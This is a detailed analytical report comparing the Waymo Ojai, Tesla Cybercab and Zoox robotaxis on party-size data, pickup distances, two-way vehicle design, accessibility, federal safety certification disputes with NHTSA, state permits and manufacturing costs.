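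If the 90% describes driving in general, it may not apply to taxis, because surveys of private cars count the driver as an occupant. The U.S. Department of Energy's *In 2022 the Average Number of Occupants Per Trip for Household Vehicles* (2024) gives an average of 1.5 people per trip, with 1.4 in cars, 1.7 in SUVs and crossovers, and 2.1 in vans. When a parent drives a teenager to soccer practice, a survey records two people on the way there and one on the way back. A robotaxi could take the teenager alone, if its operator allowed that.

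People also hire cars for different trips from the ones they drive themselves. Four friends going out to drink, for example, have more reason to call a taxi than a commuter who owns a car. Leaving out the driver lowers the estimate of taxi party size based on private-car figures, but the different mix of trips could raise it, so measuring party size requires data from taxis.

The best data on party size come from Waymo's reports to California regulators. Karim Dia Toubajie, a designer at Toyota Connected Europe, charted the figures for the third quarter of 2025, before the Ojai carried the public. The first column of percentages below comes from Teslarati's *Waymo rider data hints that Tesla’s Cybercab strategy might be the smartest*, and the other two are calculated from it.

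| Passengers aboard | Share of all trips | Share of trips with passengers | Share of passengers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | – | – |
| One | 71% | 75% | 54% |
| Two | 15% | 16% | 23% |
| Three | 6% | 6% | 14% |
| Four | 3% | 3% | 9% |

It isn't clear what the trips with no passengers were, though Tesla North's *Tesla’s Two-Seat Cybercab Design Justified by New Waymo Data* (2025) suggests deliveries or repositioning. Of the trips with passengers, 90.5% (86 out of 95) carried one or two people, which is very close to Musk's figure.

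Groups of three or four are too large for a Cybercab. They make up less than a tenth of trips but 23% of passengers.

Musk was also talking about a share of miles, not trips. If groups of three or four took trips twice as long as everyone else's, groups of one or two would account for about 83% of the miles driven with passengers, less than their share of trips.

The California filings offer a rough way to check whether larger groups do travel farther. Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles them, lists the monthly number of trips and passengers, the miles driven with passengers aboard, and the combined distance traveled by all passengers. That last total counts a mile traveled by two people as two miles, as Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California’s driverless taxis* (2026) explains.

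From July to September 2025, trips averaged 1.40 passengers, close to the 1.38 that the table implies. Dividing the passengers' combined distance by the miles driven with passengers aboard gives an average of 1.34 people in the car per mile. This is slightly lower than the average per trip, so larger groups seem to have taken slightly shorter trips, if anything. Musk's 90% figure therefore fits Waymo's Californian customers in 2025 well, whether it refers to trips or miles.

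The 2026 data make this less certain. The average number of passengers per trip rose from 1.26 in March to 1.56 in April. People's habits are unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so Waymo may have started counting passengers differently. If the higher number is right, and pairs and larger groups all became more common by the same proportion, about one trip in seven has too many passengers for a Cybercab.

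Averages over longer periods fall between those two numbers. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim found an average of about 1.4 passengers across 13.8 million Waymo trips between August 2023 and December 2025. Waymo (2025) assumes 1.5 when it estimates the emissions its service avoids. Averages for private cars are similar only by coincidence, because they include the driver.

A two-seater excludes some kinds of riders more than others. *Understanding Party Size in Ride-Hailing* (Dean, 2025) used a household survey from the Minneapolis–St. Paul area to study who travels in groups. Households with more children were more likely to use ride-hailing for group trips than for solo ones. Lower-income households used ride-hailing less often than others, but when they did, they were more likely to travel in groups and their groups were larger.

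### What a mixed fleet costs

Tesla can serve these groups because it still runs Model Ys alongside the Cybercabs. But if only some of its cars can take a group, the nearest suitable one will usually be farther away.

Simple geometry gives the size of this effect. Suppose idle cars stand evenly spread across a city, and each one serves the area closest to it. With a quarter as many cars, each has to serve four times the area. A square with four times the area is only twice as wide, so the typical distance to a car doubles. In general:

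pickup distance is proportional to 1 / √(idle cars per square mile)

If only a quarter of the idle cars can take a party of three, the nearest suitable car is about twice as far away as it would be if they all could.

Waymo's cars in California drove about one mile to each pickup in the second quarter of 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's data. Rides averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The table below is based on the assumptions that cars would drive an average of one mile to each pickup if every car could take every party, and that 9.5% of parties have three or four people.

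| Share of idle cars that can take a large party | Pickup distance, large parties | Average pickup distance, all parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.0 mile | 1.00 mile |
| 50% | 1.4 miles | 1.04 miles |
| 25% | 2.0 miles | 1.10 miles |
| 10% | 3.2 miles | 1.21 miles |

If a quarter of the idle cars can take large parties, the fleet drives about 0.1 extra miles per booking, less than 2% of the 5.25 miles a car would otherwise drive for a pickup and a ride. Most of the inconvenience falls on the large parties, who wait longer. At an average speed of 15 mph, each extra mile adds four minutes to their wait.

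Sending two Cybercabs to each large party would be much more wasteful. The second car would add at least 5.25 miles to each of these trips, or 0.5 miles per booking averaged across the whole fleet. It would also split up the group.

The table assumes that solo riders and pairs take whichever car is nearest, including the larger ones. Because the larger cars could serve everyone, they would be busier than the Cybercabs and make up a smaller share of the idle cars than of the fleet. If Tesla instead reserved the larger cars for large parties, and they were a quarter of the idle cars, solo riders and pairs could use only the other three-quarters, and their average pickup distance would rise to about 1.15 miles. The average for all parties would be about 1.23 miles, 23% more than if every car could take anyone.

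In practice, cars and customers aren't evenly spread, either. Groups gather at places like airports and stadiums, so Tesla could shorten their waits by keeping Model Ys nearby. But on a Saturday night, when many groups want one at once, waits could be far longer than those in the table. Whether the extra driving costs more than Tesla saves on a smaller car depends on the cost per mile, but the extra distance is small enough to be a weak argument against building a two-seater.

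### Driving in either direction

The main benefit of Zoox's two-way design is that the vehicle never has to back out. It can pull into a driveway or dead-end alley and leave with the other end in front. A conventional car would have to reverse into traffic or make a three-point turn.

Driving in both directions does not completely remove the need to turn around. If the vehicle just switched direction on a two-way street, it would be on the wrong side of the road, so it still has to cross to the other lane. It can do that with a U-turn if the street is wide enough. Zoox says its vehicle has a turning circle of 8.4 meters, while many ordinary cars need about 11.

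The tight turning circle is partly a by-product of the design. Either pair of wheels may lead, so both have to steer. When the rear wheels turn in the opposite direction to the front ones, the vehicle follows a tighter curve:

- front wheels steering: turning radius = wheelbase / tan(steering angle)
- both pairs steering equally: turning radius = wheelbase / (2 × tan(steering angle))

Steering both the front and rear wheels halves the turning radius for a given steering angle and wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles). This makes it easier to pull in and out of short spaces at the curb.

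Identical ends also simplify manufacturing and repairs. The vehicle looks the same when turned 180 degrees, so a part from the front left corner can also fit at the rear right. This means Zoox can design fewer different parts and keep fewer kinds of spares. The company also says that steering at both ends provides a backup. But it has to buy two of some things that an ordinary car needs only one of, including the steering equipment. Each end also needs both headlights and taillights, and the vehicle has to switch between them when it changes direction.

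A Zoox also needs doors on both sides. On a two-way American street, the curb is to the right of the direction of travel, and because a Zoox can drive in either direction, either side may face the curb. At roadside stops it opens only the curbside doors, so riders can get out without stepping into traffic. Riders in an Ojai or a Cybercab can do that too if they choose the curbside door.

Crash protection is more complicated. In a head-on crash, a rider facing forward moves toward the seat belt and airbag, while a rider facing backward presses into the seat. In an ordinary car, designers know which way each seat will face. In a Zoox, any seat might face either way, so all four need equipment for both cases. By the manual's counts, the vehicle has 16 airbags:

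- four frontal airbags, which drop from the ceiling in front of each seat
- two horseshoe-shaped airbags, one for each driving direction, which protect riders from the side and give the frontal airbags something to press against
- two rear airbags behind the head restraints, which keep debris out of the cabin
- four side airbags, which protect the pelvis
- four airbags inside the seat cushions

In a high-speed frontal crash, the cushion airbags inflate only under riders who are facing forward. They raise the front edge of the seat so that the rider is less likely to slide under the belt. Which airbags the system fires therefore has to depend on the direction of travel.

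Zoox promises equal crash protection for all its riders, and argues that most carmakers aim for a five-star crash rating only in the front seats. Its brochure includes no test results showing equal protection. The layout could plausibly provide it because every seat has the same equipment, but that doesn't guarantee the same protection for people facing opposite ways.

Two of the four seats face backward at any moment, which may bother riders who get motion sick. A party of one or two can start the ride facing forward, but according to the manual, the direction of travel may change along the way, which would leave them riding backward. A party of three or four has to put someone in a backward-facing seat.

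### Children, wheelchair users and blind riders

Some passengers may be unable to use a robotaxi even if it has enough seats. The table summarizes the companies' published rules. Waymo's rules cover its whole fleet, and Zoox's date from 2025, when its rides were free.

| | Waymo | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children | Under-18s ride as guests; under-8s sit in the back in a car seat or booster | None under 13 | None under 8; under-18s need an adult |
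| Folded wheelchair | In the trunk, up to 42 × 12.5 × 36 inches | In the trunk, if small | On the cabin floor; may take up a rider's space |
| Rider seated in a wheelchair | No provision | No provision | No provision |

Waymo is the only one of the three that clearly accepts small children. Parents have to bring their own car seats, but Waymo says the rear seats have the standard anchors for them. The Cybercab lacks these anchors. Tesla's age limit also weakens its argument about party size. A parent with a six-year-old is a party of two and counts toward Musk's 90%, but can't ride in a Cybercab under the current rules. The share of parties the car can serve is therefore somewhat lower than the share that would fit in it.

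NHTSA's August 2025 letter includes Zoox's age limits and describes them as consistent with Zoox's terms of service. Like the weather limits in the same letter, they may not apply to paid rides.

None of the three vehicles appears to take an occupied wheelchair. All three companies' instructions mention only folded wheelchairs, which excludes people who can't leave their chairs and many who use powered chairs that don't fold.

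Tesla has promoted the Cybercab to wheelchair users. Basenor's *Tesla Cybercab's Accessibility Features Confirmed by Lead Engineer* (2026) reports that the seat is as high as a standard wheelchair's and that the doors leave room to park a wheelchair alongside. The Autopian, a car website, objected that a low two-door car is a poor choice for a wheelchair user and that Tesla could have made the Cybercab properly accessible.

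The Cybercab's seat is level with a wheelchair's, which probably helps people who can move across by themselves. But the trunk is at the back, and there is no driver to load the wheelchair. Someone traveling alone would have to fold it, lift it into the trunk and then get to the seat without it. The Ojai has the same problem. In a Zoox the wheelchair goes in the cabin, which saves the trip to the trunk, but someone still has to lift it in.

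According to EVwire, Tesla has since said it is designing an autonomous vehicle specifically for wheelchair users, but it gave no date. In 2025 Tesla added an option to its app that directs wheelchair users to other companies' services.

Any robotaxi spares blind riders with guide dogs the serious problem of being turned away by human drivers. Lucy Greco, a blind accessibility expert, says drivers have refused to take her because of her guide dog, and one made her get out after the ride had begun. In Evinced's *Zoox, accessibility, and the curb*, Greco tests a Zoox in Las Vegas and compares it with Waymo's service. Evinced has an interest in the subject because it sells accessibility software, but the problems it describes are specific enough to be useful.

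Waymo's cars make a sound that blind riders can follow to the door. In the Zoox, Greco heard nothing to indicate where to sit or how to start the ride, and could not easily find the start button on the touchscreen. The vehicle often stopped several feet from the curb and had no grab bar. The only braille was on the emergency call button, and Greco accidentally called support when touching it to read it.

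One expert's visit can't show how often these problems occur, and Zoox may have fixed some of them. eWeek's *Zoox Robotaxi Refresh Hinges on NHTSA Decision for Driverless Design* (2026) reports that the company updated the vehicle for production in June. Most of the problems would be fairly easy to fix with spoken instructions and better labels. Stopping closer to the curb could be harder, because it also depends on traffic and parked cars.

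The Ojai has embedded braille and works with screen readers. Waymo says it developed the vehicle with input from riders and community partners. Tesla tells Cybercab riders to identify their car by its license plate and the color of its front light bar, which doesn't help riders who can't see. The Cybercab's door opens automatically, which may help once the rider is close enough.

After Waymo's cars stopped in the road during the December 2025 power outage in San Francisco, Erik Knaresboro of the advocacy group Streets of Equality raised a harder problem in comments to Evinced. A blind passenger in a stranded car may not know where the traffic is or whether it's safe to get out. All three companies let riders talk to support staff, who could describe the surroundings, but only if the connection works and someone is free to answer. If communications fail, Zoox's manual directs riders to emergency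 handles in two diagonally opposite window wells, which a blind rider would have to find by touch.

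## Vehicles without a steering wheel: federal rules and state permits

The Cybercab and the Zoox have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Leaving these out saves space and parts, but US safety rules are written for cars that have them. Waymo avoided the problem by keeping conventional controls in the Ojai. Zoox obtained a temporary exemption from some of the rules. Tesla declared that the Cybercab meets every applicable rule. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into that declaration on the day paid rides began.

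### Self-certification

Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026) explains that US carmakers, unlike those in most other countries, don't need a regulator's approval before launching a new model. Instead, they self-certify, declaring that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which NHTSA writes and which cover equipment and crash protection. NHTSA can investigate later if a certified vehicle appears not to comply.

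The law forbids a manufacturer to issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate was false or misleading in an important respect. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA quoted this passage to Tesla.

Cars without manual controls have trouble meeting federal safety standards because many of the standards specify a part as well as a result. In one basic test, FMVSS 135, the brake standard, requires a car to stop within 70 meters from 100 km/h (62 mph), which a car with good brakes can do whether a person or a computer is driving. But the standard also requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and the test procedure specifies how hard the tester may press the pedal. A car with no pedal could stop in 50 meters and still not comply with the standard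 as written.

Other standards require mirrors and windshield wipers, which help a driver see, and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. In 2022, NHTSA amended its crash-protection standards to clarify how they apply to vehicles without manual controls, since passengers need protection whether or not a person is driving. The rule did not change the requirements for brake pedals and mirrors.

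A robotaxi company can therefore keep the controls, certify a vehicle without them, or ask for an exemption.

| | Keep the controls | Certify without them | Obtain an exemption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle | Waymo Ojai | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
| NHTSA decision needed before paid rides | No | No | Yes |
| Limit on numbers under these rules | None | None | 2,500 per 12 months |
| Sale to the public under these rules | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
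| Main legal risk | Few, as far as controls are concerned | NHTSA may reject the certification | NHTSA may change the conditions or withdraw the exemption |

The Ojai is the simplest case because a person can still drive it. TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* notes that Zoox's vehicle needs federal approval that Waymo's current fleet does not. That fleet already included Ojais when the article was published. The steering wheel keeps Waymo out of the dispute over missing controls, though it doesn't prove that the vehicle meets every standard. A separate federal rule restricting Chinese vehicle technology matters for the Ojai because Zeekr builds it in China.

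### Zoox's first attempt

Zoox originally took Tesla's current approach, announcing in July 2022 that it had certified its vehicle as meeting all applicable standards. NHTSA (2025) describes Zoox as an industry outlier for doing this instead of seeking an exemption. Public material had suggested to the agency that the vehicle might not comply, so in September 2022 it issued a Special Order, a legal demand for information. Zoox replied in November.

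The reply did not satisfy NHTSA, which in March 2023 opened an audit query, a formal inquiry into how Zoox had certified its vehicles. NHTSA staff inspected two of the vehicles, and in December 2024 the agency sent Zoox a report listing "multiple apparent noncompliances".

Zoox never conceded that it had been wrong to certify its vehicles. In its June 2025 request for an exemption, it said it had done so in good faith, on a reasonable reading of the standards. It added that NHTSA had previously accepted that a driver's seat and at least some manual controls were not required. Zoox argued that this made the rules ambiguous and that NHTSA could have resolved the ambiguity by issuing an interpretation. NHTSA maintained that the standards did require certain hand and foot controls, as well as aids to human vision such as wipers and mirrors, and that Zoox would need an exemption.

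The inquiry covered 64 vehicles and lasted 29 months. NHTSA closed it on 4 August 2025, when it granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicle. The agency therefore never made a final ruling on whether Zoox's certification was valid, so Tesla may be able to make a similar argument.

### The demonstration exemption

US law allows NHTSA to exempt vehicles for limited purposes such as research and demonstrations. For years the agency used this power only for imported vehicles, including 347 with automated driving systems between 2016 and 2024. It extended the exemption program to US manufacturers in April 2025, and Zoox was the first to benefit.

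The exemption let Zoox carry the public but not charge fares. NHTSA also ruled out less direct ways of earning money from rides and deliveries, such as subscriptions. Zoox had argued in its request that the law did not prohibit commercial activity, so the ban seems to have been NHTSA's choice.

Besides the speed and weather limits described earlier, NHTSA set conditions on how Zoox ran the service:

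- Zoox could operate no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of driving and met with the agency.
- A trained remote assistant had to be on duty whenever vehicles were operating, ready to make any of them stop or pull over.
- Staff could drive a vehicle remotely only in limited circumstances, such as recovering or repositioning it.
- Zoox had to report crashes and injuries within one business day, and within five business days any vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes without being able to proceed unaided.
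- Labels inside and outside had to warn people that the vehicle was exempt from some standards. Zoox also had to cover or remove any statement that it complied with all of them.

The permission lasted a year and applied only to vehicles on an attached list, so Zoox had to ask again before adding more. When it expired, Zoox had to show that it had exported the vehicles, destroyed them or taken them off public roads, unless it had other permission to run them. These terms suit a trial but would make it very hard to run a growing taxi business.

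### The exemption for paid rides

Zoox applied for a broader exemption on 22 August 2025, 18 days after receiving its first. NHTSA asked for more information and published the application for comment in March 2026. It granted the exemption in July, effective from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028.

NHTSA can grant a temporary exemption only if it finds that the exemption serves the public interest and is consistent with the aims of federal vehicle safety law. The application must also meet one of four legal tests. Zoox chose the test described in NHTSA's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), under which it had to show that complying with the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

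Because the test was overall safety, Zoox did not have to show an equivalent for every missing part. Nor did it have to show that its vehicle was safer than an ordinary car. A strength in one area could in principle offset a weakness in another. This suits a vehicle whose design differs from a normal car's in many ways, but it leaves a lot to the regulator's judgment, because there is no simple formula for weighing, say, better airbags against worse visibility.

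The exemption covers only certain requirements in each of eight standards, and Zoox still has to meet the rest. NHTSA explains in its notice that the vehicle has no brake pedal because Zoox never intended a human to drive it. The other reasons in the table are inferences from the standards and the vehicle's design.

| Standard | Subject | Likely conflict with Zoox's design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FMVSS 103 | Windshield defrosting and defogging | No driver has to see through the glass |
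| FMVSS 104 | Windshield wiping and washing | No driver has to see through the glass |
| FMVSS 108 | Lights and reflectors | Either end can be the front, and there is no steering wheel to cancel the turn signals |
| FMVSS 111 | Rear visibility | No mirrors |
| FMVSS 135 | Brakes | No brake pedal |
| FMVSS 201 | Protection when occupants hit the interior | The standard requires padded sun visors at the front seats |
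| FMVSS 205 | Window glass | Some requirements exist to give a driver a clear view |
| FMVSS 208 | Crash protection | Airbag warning labels normally go on a sun visor |

Federal law limits this kind of exemption to 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period, so Zoox can deploy at most 5,000 over the two years. It had 105 vehicles in July 2026, so the cap mainly affects its later growth.

NHTSA Administrator Jonathan Morrison told Reuters that the vehicle's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant car, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately. The exemption therefore requires Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and base all its remote operators in the United States, according to Carrier Management (2026), which carried the Reuters report. Zoox can't sell the vehicles to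 the public.

NHTSA can adjust these conditions through its Operational Authorizations and can withdraw the exemption if serious safety problems appear. Tesla has to follow the general rules on reporting crashes and fixing defects, but self-certification doesn't subject it to comparable conditions.

### Tesla's certification of the Cybercab

In late July 2026, Carrier Management reported that Tesla had begun producing the Cybercab but had not said how it would satisfy federal regulators. By the time commercial rides began in Austin on 3 September, Tesla had told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as compliant with all applicable standards and planned to expand the service gradually.

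NHTSA opened audit query AQ26002 the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the query covers 1,000 vehicles, although only a small number were carrying paying passengers at the start. The agency is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, particularly how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

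A week later NHTSA followed up with a Special Order of 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. According to Lambert, Tesla could face penalties of up to $139 million if it failed to answer fully and truthfully. In one request, NHTSA asks which standards Tesla considers inapplicable to a car with no driver.

Tesla has not published its legal argument, but this request suggests what it might be. Manufacturers must certify that a vehicle meets all *applicable* standards. Tesla could argue that a rule meant to help a human driver control the car doesn't apply to a car that no human can drive. A brake pedal in a Cybercab would be a part that nobody is supposed to use, and it might create a danger if a passenger pressed it. NHTSA's earlier acceptance that some controls aren't required, as Zoox described it, would also help Tesla.

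But the wording of the brake standard is a serious obstacle, because it requires a foot control to activate the brakes and doesn't limit this to cars with drivers. NHTSA also rejected much the same argument from Zoox, and it has been proposing exceptions for vehicles without controls, which would be unnecessary if the standards didn't apply to them anyway. Tesla could reply that regulators sometimes amend a rule only to clarify it. On the public evidence, though, NHTSA has the stronger case on the brake pedal.

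Tesla may also argue that it certified the Cybercab with temporary controls fitted. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that NHTSA asks in its Special Order whether Tesla did this. NHTSA's opening document also says that the Cybercab lacks "permanently attached" manual controls, which suggests that the agency has not ruled out removable ones. Tesla has built some Cybercabs with steering wheels, so it could conceivably have tested a car with controls and then removed them. That would raise a different legal problem, because a manufacturer may not disable safety equipment that the standards require.

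Tesla had until 30 September to answer. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla responded, but the public version of its answer has a single sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." As of Rivers's report on 6 November, outsiders could not tell which argument Tesla had made, and NHTSA had not announced a finding.

The Zoox inquiry gives some idea of how long this could take.

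| | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certification made public | July 2022 | September 2026 |
| Special Order | 6 September 2022 | 10 September 2026 |
| Company's reply | 7 November 2022 | By 30 October 2026 |
| Audit query opened | 3 March 2023 | 3 September 2026 |
| Vehicles covered | 64 | About 1,000 |
| Inspection findings | December 2024 | None announced by 6 November 2026 |
| Outcome | Exemption, August 2025 | Open |

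NHTSA has moved faster with Tesla than it did with Zoox, opening the audit immediately instead of waiting for answers to a Special Order. But the agency sent Zoox its inspection findings 21 months after opening that audit, and Zoox kept vehicles on public roads in the meantime. Tesla may likewise be able to run Cybercabs for a long time before NHTSA reaches a conclusion.

If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab didn't comply, Tesla would normally have to recall the cars. Many Tesla recalls require only a software update, but an update couldn't add a brake pedal. Tesla could install controls, seek an exemption as Zoox did, or challenge the decision. An exemption would bring the cap of 2,500 vehicles and might also interfere with Tesla's plans to sell the car. On 21 October, Tesla's Lars Moravy said the company was trying to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026.

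### Changes to the standards

NHTSA is already rewriting the rules at the center of this dispute. In September 2026 it said it had begun work on eight changes over the previous year, including to the rules on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors. It hoped to finish them in the coming months, but stressed that the existing standards remained in force until then.

The proposals so far would create exceptions for vehicles that only an automated driving system can drive. In March, NHTSA proposed changing the rules on defrosters, wipers and the display that shows which gear a car is in. It also proposed changing the rule on tire information labels, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

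The brake proposal followed on 26 June. It would remove the requirement for a foot pedal in these vehicles and adapt the tests that depend on one. NHTSA later gave the public an extra 30 days to comment.

*NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reported in late October on a further proposal covering lights and other equipment. The headline's suggestion that the changes are tailored to Tesla is only partly fair. They would help Tesla, but Zoox's vehicle also has no steering wheel, and Zoox needed exemptions from the standards on brakes, wipers and defrosters that NHTSA now wants to amend.

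None of these proposals had removed the need for an exemption by late October. Claims Journal reported on 22 October that the changes were not complete, and a proposal has no legal force until NHTSA considers the comments and issues a final rule. Some of the changes would also help one company more than the other. NHTSA's September announcement mentions subjects that correspond to five of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption: brakes, lighting, rear visibility, wiping and, if the work on wipers includes the defroster proposal, defrosting. It doesn't mention interior impacts, window glass or crash protection, so Zoox might still need a narrower exemption for those.

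A final rule wouldn't necessarily settle the Cybercab inquiry either. It could make cars built afterwards legal without a pedal, but whether Tesla certified the existing ones correctly depends on the standards in force when it built them. In practice, NHTSA might see little point in pursuing Tesla over a requirement it had just abolished.

### No federal driving test

None of the standards discussed so far measures how well a robotaxi drives. They can require effective brakes, but not software that detects a pedestrian and brakes in time. When NHTSA granted Zoox's exemption in July, it said it wanted to speed up work on the "first-ever" performance standards for automated vehicles, in partnership with a branch of the engineering organization SAE, according to CarScoops (2026).

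Morrison told Reuters in July that NHTSA expected to finish the first federal standards of this kind before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, Carrier Management reported. NHTSA plans to ask the public how it should assess these systems. It wants objective, repeatable tests that cover the driving skills a system needs and the places where it will operate. Such tests are much harder to write than a requirement for a brake pedal, because if a company knows the test scenarios in advance, its software may do well on them and still handle unfamiliar situations badly.

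For now, the agency mostly deals with bad driving after it happens, by investigating defects and pressing for recalls. In July it told the industry to fix a pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. The administration was also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, partly in response to such incidents.

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program in which companies would have submitted automated vehicles for federal review and oversight. It withdrew the plan on the day it published its brake-pedal proposal, as the law firm Crowell reports in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

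Safety advocates are worried because, if NHTSA finishes its current changes first, carmakers will be able to leave out the human controls before any federal standard tests the system that replaces the driver. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer groups and insurers, has argued for years that automated vehicles should have to pass a "vision test" showing that they can detect and respond to their surroundings. The missing pedals matter less, since a rider in the back of an Ojai can't use its pedals either.

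### Whether Tesla gains from its approach

Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) argues that self-certification could give Tesla a huge advantage over Zoox if NHTSA doesn't challenge it, because Tesla would face no production cap. According to the article, Tesla is betting that its interpretation will survive the inquiry or that NHTSA will change the rules before the disagreement has serious consequences. Moravy has described a "great relationship" with Morrison and said that Tesla has been open with the agency about the Cybercab for years.

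The bet looks better for Tesla than it did for Zoox in 2022, since the government now wants to remove these requirements. Tesla has also avoided the eleven-month wait Zoox had for its second exemption. But not having a cap has made little practical difference so far, since NHTSA's estimate of 1,000 Cybercabs is well below the 2,500 a year that an exemption would allow.

Tesla's risk grows with every car it builds. If NHTSA rejects the certification, fixing a few hundred cars in Tesla's own fleet would be manageable, but fixing many thousands, some of them owned by customers, would be far more expensive. Zoox has accepted a cap and close supervision, and in return its vehicles are legal until at least July 2028, as long as it meets the conditions.

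### State permits

Federal rules determine whether a company may put a vehicle on the market. States decide who may carry passengers in it and on what terms, and their approaches differ widely.

California has the most demanding system of the four states compared here. A company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to operate driverless cars and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in them. Both agencies have separate stages for testing and for full commercial service, and companies may not charge for driverless rides during the testing stage. Waymo has completed the process and can charge for rides in the Ojai.

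Nevada also divides oversight between two agencies. A company certifies its vehicles to the motor vehicle department and needs a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority to run a ride service. The state can limit fleet size. Tesla asked to run 5,000 robotaxis in Nevada and the state approved 10, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*.

Texas used to let driverless cars operate without a special state permit. Under a 2025 law that took full effect in May 2026, companies need authorization from the state's motor vehicle department, but they get it largely by declaring that they meet the requirements. Arizona similarly relies on companies' written statements and their plans for dealing with police and other emergency workers. It also requires a permit for ride-hailing.

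The table shows the latest confirmed position of each company. A dash means that its status is unclear.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Paid driverless rides, including in the Ojai | Rides in Model Ys with a human aboard (February 2026) | Free driverless rides (summer 2026) |
| Nevada | – | Permission for 10 robotaxis (September 2026) | Paid driverless rides since August 2026 |
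| Texas | Paid driverless rides | Paid Cybercab rides since September 2026 | Free driverless rides (summer 2026) |
| Arizona | Paid driverless rides, including in the Ojai | Ride-hailing permit since November 2025 | – |

A company needs both federal and state approval, as Zoox's case shows. NHTSA's exemption allowed Zoox to charge fares anywhere in the country, subject to state rules, but it began only in Las Vegas. Around the time of the grant, Just Auto reported that Zoox was working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their conditions for commercial service.

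Tesla launched the Cybercab in Texas, which asks for much less evidence than California does. In October it planned to extend the service to Dallas in November. Texas law still requires a driverless car's automated driving system to comply with applicable federal law and safety standards, and Arizona asks companies to state that their vehicles carry the federal certification label or have an exemption. So if NHTSA rejected Tesla's certification, the company could also have trouble with its state permissions.

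## What each vehicle costs to build, and where it is built

Waymo probably pays about $120,000 for each finished Ojai, including an import tariff of nearly $50,000. Tesla sells the Cybercab for $29,990 but hasn't said what it costs to make. Neither Amazon nor Zoox has published a unit cost. The tariff accounts for more than half of the gap between the Ojai's cost and the Cybercab's price, and sensors account for a fairly small part.

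### From factory to service

Zeekr ships the Ojai from its factory in Ningbo, China, without any self-driving or connectivity technology, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo to Deploy New Ojai Robotaxi to Expand Public Rides*. Waymo and the auto supplier Magna then fit it out in Mesa, Arizona.

The Mesa plant covers 239,000 square feet and began by equipping Jaguars, according to Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025). After installing the equipment, workers must check that the whole system is ready to carry riders. Waymo said in 2025 that cars for its Phoenix fleet could drive themselves out of the plant and pick up their first passengers in under 30 minutes. Cars for other cities could enter service within hours of reaching their depots.

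Tesla builds the Cybercab at its Texas factory, where it hopes to use an "unboxed" assembly process. In an ordinary car factory, workers weld and paint a complete body shell, then install the seats, dashboard and wiring through the door openings as the shell moves along a single line. In the unboxed process, Tesla would finish large sections of the car separately, at the same time, and join them near the end. Workers could bolt the seats to an open floor, for example, instead of maneuvering them through a door.

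According to Fortune (2025), Tesla believes that working on the sections in parallel could cut costs by up to 50%. More people and robots can reach each section at once, and the line can be shorter. But the large, already painted sections have to fit together precisely, and a mistake may not show up until final assembly.

It isn't clear how much of this process Tesla is using, and the 50% saving is still a target. Tesla's July shareholder update lists the Cybercab line as in production but doesn't describe how the line works. EVwire (2026) mentions a new high-volume paint process and pictures of gold Cybercab bodies moving down the line. These details are compatible with unboxed assembly, but they don't show how many sections Tesla finishes separately.

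Zoox assembles its vehicle at its factory in Hayward, California, a short drive from San Francisco, where it gives rides. It therefore avoids a tariff on finished vehicles, although it may still pay duties on imported parts. Unlike Waymo, Zoox doesn't start with another carmaker's body, so it has to cover the whole cost of designing and tooling a vehicle that nobody else uses.

### Stated capacity and recorded output

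All three companies' factories could in principle build far more vehicles than they have so far.

| | Stated annual capacity | Recorded so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, Mesa | Tens of thousands at full capacity, all models | More than 3,200 Ojai base vehicles imported by early August 2026; hundreds finished |
| Tesla, Texas | More than 125,000 Cybercabs | About 1,000 Cybercabs by early September 2026 (NHTSA estimate) |
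| Zoox, Hayward | More than 10,000 at full scale | 105 vehicles in the fleet in July 2026 |

In the spring, Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed the Cybercab as in pilot production and gave no capacity. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), published in July, gave the figure of more than 125,000, with a warning that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate.

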